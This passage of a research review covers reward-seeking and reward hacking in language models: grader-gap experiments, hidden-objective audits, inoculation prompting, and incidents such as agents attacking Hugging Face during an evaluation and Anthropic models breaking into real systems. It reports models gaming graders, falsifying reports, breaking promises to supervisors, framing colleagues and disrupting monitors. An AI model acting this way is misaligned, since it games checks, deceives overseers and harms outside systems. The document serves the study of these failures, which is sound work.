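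Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, developed a test of this kind. They define reward-seeking as representing the grader and acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, an evaluation or a monitor. The test doesn't distinguish whether a model seeks approval as its final aim or to protect some other aim.

Telling a model in its prompt what the grader likes is unreliable, because capable models can be suspicious of such claims. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on invented articles, papers and textbooks that treated a claim as true. One such claim was that graders reward Python's list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list, over ordinary loops.

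If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be pursuing reward. It may also have concluded that users like comprehensions, or just have become more familiar with them. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers loops. The other copy's documents have the preferences the other way round. The measure is

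grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share of comprehensions when the developer prefers them.

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap near zero. Both sets of documents discuss both styles, so any extra familiarity with a style cancels out. The researchers ran the same comparison with users in place of the developer, and with a fictional European regulation as a control.

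They applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a run that trained its capabilities with reward but included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. In comparisons between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed fairly flat and close to zero. The training had evidently made the model more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

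The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and later finds that it can't finish the task without it. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, much more so than for the early version. A second test, in which the model could avoid negative consequences only by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. A good honesty score for the late version might therefore reflect only its belief that someone was grading honesty.

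The researchers tested the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to reward hack. That model's gap on comprehensions averaged 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, consistent with Redwood's impression that it had absorbed hacking less deeply. Three other models had been trained to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, each showed the largest effect for the authority it was trained to flatter.

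This is the best evidence so far against the simple version of Turner's claim, because the intervention changed only the model's beliefs and its behaviour followed the grader. Caution is still warranted because the unmodified gpt-oss model already had a gap of 33 points, so some sensitivity to graders is present without deliberate training in hacking. Later versions of o3 may also have absorbed the invented facts better or been more able to act on them, although the flat results for other authorities make this less likely. The versions tested had not received the safety training that precedes a release.

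Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that learned in training that reward models have 52 particular biases. The researchers trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited the others. All the 52 behaviours have in common is that the model believed they earned high scores, so separate habits can't explain why it exploited biases it wasn't trained to exploit. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions as reward training continued. In a similar example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

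None of this requires a model to have plans beyond its current task. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that today's models mostly try to please the grader without ulterior motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes such models as easier to defend against than schemers, because copies that each care about their own reward don't share an aim, while schemers would cooperate toward some long-term goal. It still predicts that reward-seeking models will become very dangerous if they greatly exceed human abilities.

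Reward-seeking also makes a model harder to correct. If a designer penalises dishonesty, an honest model and a reward-seeking one may respond the same way when graded. The penalty may only teach the reward-seeking model more about what graders reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend looking for reward-seeking throughout training, when designers can still compare early and late versions.

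### Interest in the scorer in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they inferred that the agents wanted to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the results.

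We would expect agents that pursue a high score to take an interest in the scorer, and this behaviour worries Cohen and colleagues. But the incident happened during an evaluation, so there was no obvious training reward to win. Agents with a strongly reinforced habit of finding out what a test checks would have behaved much the same way, which is compatible with Turner's view. METR inferred the motive from records of a single incident, and noze notes that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Nobody tested whether the agents would change course if the scorer rewarded something else, so the incident only weakly supports the reward-seeking explanation.

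Some harmful behaviour seems to occur without the model pursuing reward or a hidden goal. Anthropic (2026) investigated four incidents in which its own models broke into real systems during evaluations, and found no goals beyond the assigned task. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Investigators edited the evidence it saw and reran it from points in the record, a method that is useful for any check of this kind. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, although it acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it had been wrong to rely on the model's statements about its beliefs.

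Golechha and colleagues found that, in some runs, an Olmo model worked towards an honest solution in its written reasoning but then submitted an exploit. This happened more often with a stronger KL penalty, though they did too few runs to be sure of the cause. Reading a model's reasoning can suggest an aim to test for, but changing the model's circumstances and observing what it does gives better evidence.

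### Permitting the exploit during training

A designer who can't remove every loophole can try to change what the model learns from using one. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as writing code that passes only the given tests. They remove the instruction when they use the model. They want the model to learn to exploit the tests only when asked.

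MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this on reward hacking by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. Particle News' *Anthropic study ties reward hacking to broad misalignment* reports that misalignment on other tests fell by roughly 75–90%, although the model still hacked more than 99% of the time. The title of The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* indicates that forbidding the exploit had the opposite effect.

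The contrast suggests that how far misconduct spreads depends less on the exploit than on what kind of assistant would use it in that context. A model that hacks after being told not to is practising disobedience, which appears alongside deceit and sabotage in human writing, while one that hacks with permission is following instructions.

A simpler mechanism may also contribute. Suppose a model exploits a test with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The gradient of ln p with respect to θ is 1 − p, so for one training example of the exploit, the gradient is 0.99 when p is 1%, but only 0.1 if the instruction has already raised p to 90%. Training therefore changes the parameters less when the instruction already makes the exploit likely. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives a compatible account, in which the method moves the triggers for the bad behaviour outside the ordinary range of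 prompts, so that normal use no longer sets it off.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a sharp division of this kind in two Qwen models trained on arithmetic puzzles with an exploitable test. Both models exploited the test nearly 100% of the time when the training instruction was present, but almost stopped without it.

Golechha and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained the smaller Olmo model six times, with prompts that ranged from forbidding hacks to requesting them. The model learned to hack in every run, and it learned soonest when the prompt requested hacks. The models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor, the reverse of what Anthropic had found. This may be chance, since each prompt had only one run, but the result means a designer can't assume that the method will work on another model.

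*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study in which the protection was only partial for reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Another study it cites found that prompts similar in form to the training prompt could bring the misconduct back, even when they meant the opposite. A user might write such a prompt by accident. One proposed remedy makes the permission depend on a special password token, which the developer can block once the model is in use. Some of the apparent benefit may come from using any fixed prompt in training, so a fair comparison needs a fixed control prompt that doesn't mention exploits.

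Permission to reward hack seems to work only when it is in the training prompt itself. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not inoculate models against the other misconduct that reward hacking leads to. One of the paper's prompts tells the model that the run is meant to find vulnerable environments, so exploiting them is helpful. That explanation has to be believable to a model that may know a lot about how developers train models.

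Anthropic has used the method to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. The method is easy to apply because it changes only a few lines of text, but it leaves the exploit in place. A model that passes by cheating still gets little practice at solving the problem, as became clear when Wu and Tang's models lost access to the tests.

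Inoculation also targets a different fault from reward-seeking. It can stop a model from learning that cheating is normal, but a model that follows its grader may learn only that this grader permits exploits. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes accepting some reward-seeking and directing it. The designer would train the model to aim for a high score on the current task and to adjust to the user's description of the scoring. The hope is that reward hacking would then strengthen this fairly harmless motive instead of a worse one. A user could describe scoring criteria that favour honest work, though the description would have to be good and the model would have to treat it as accurate.
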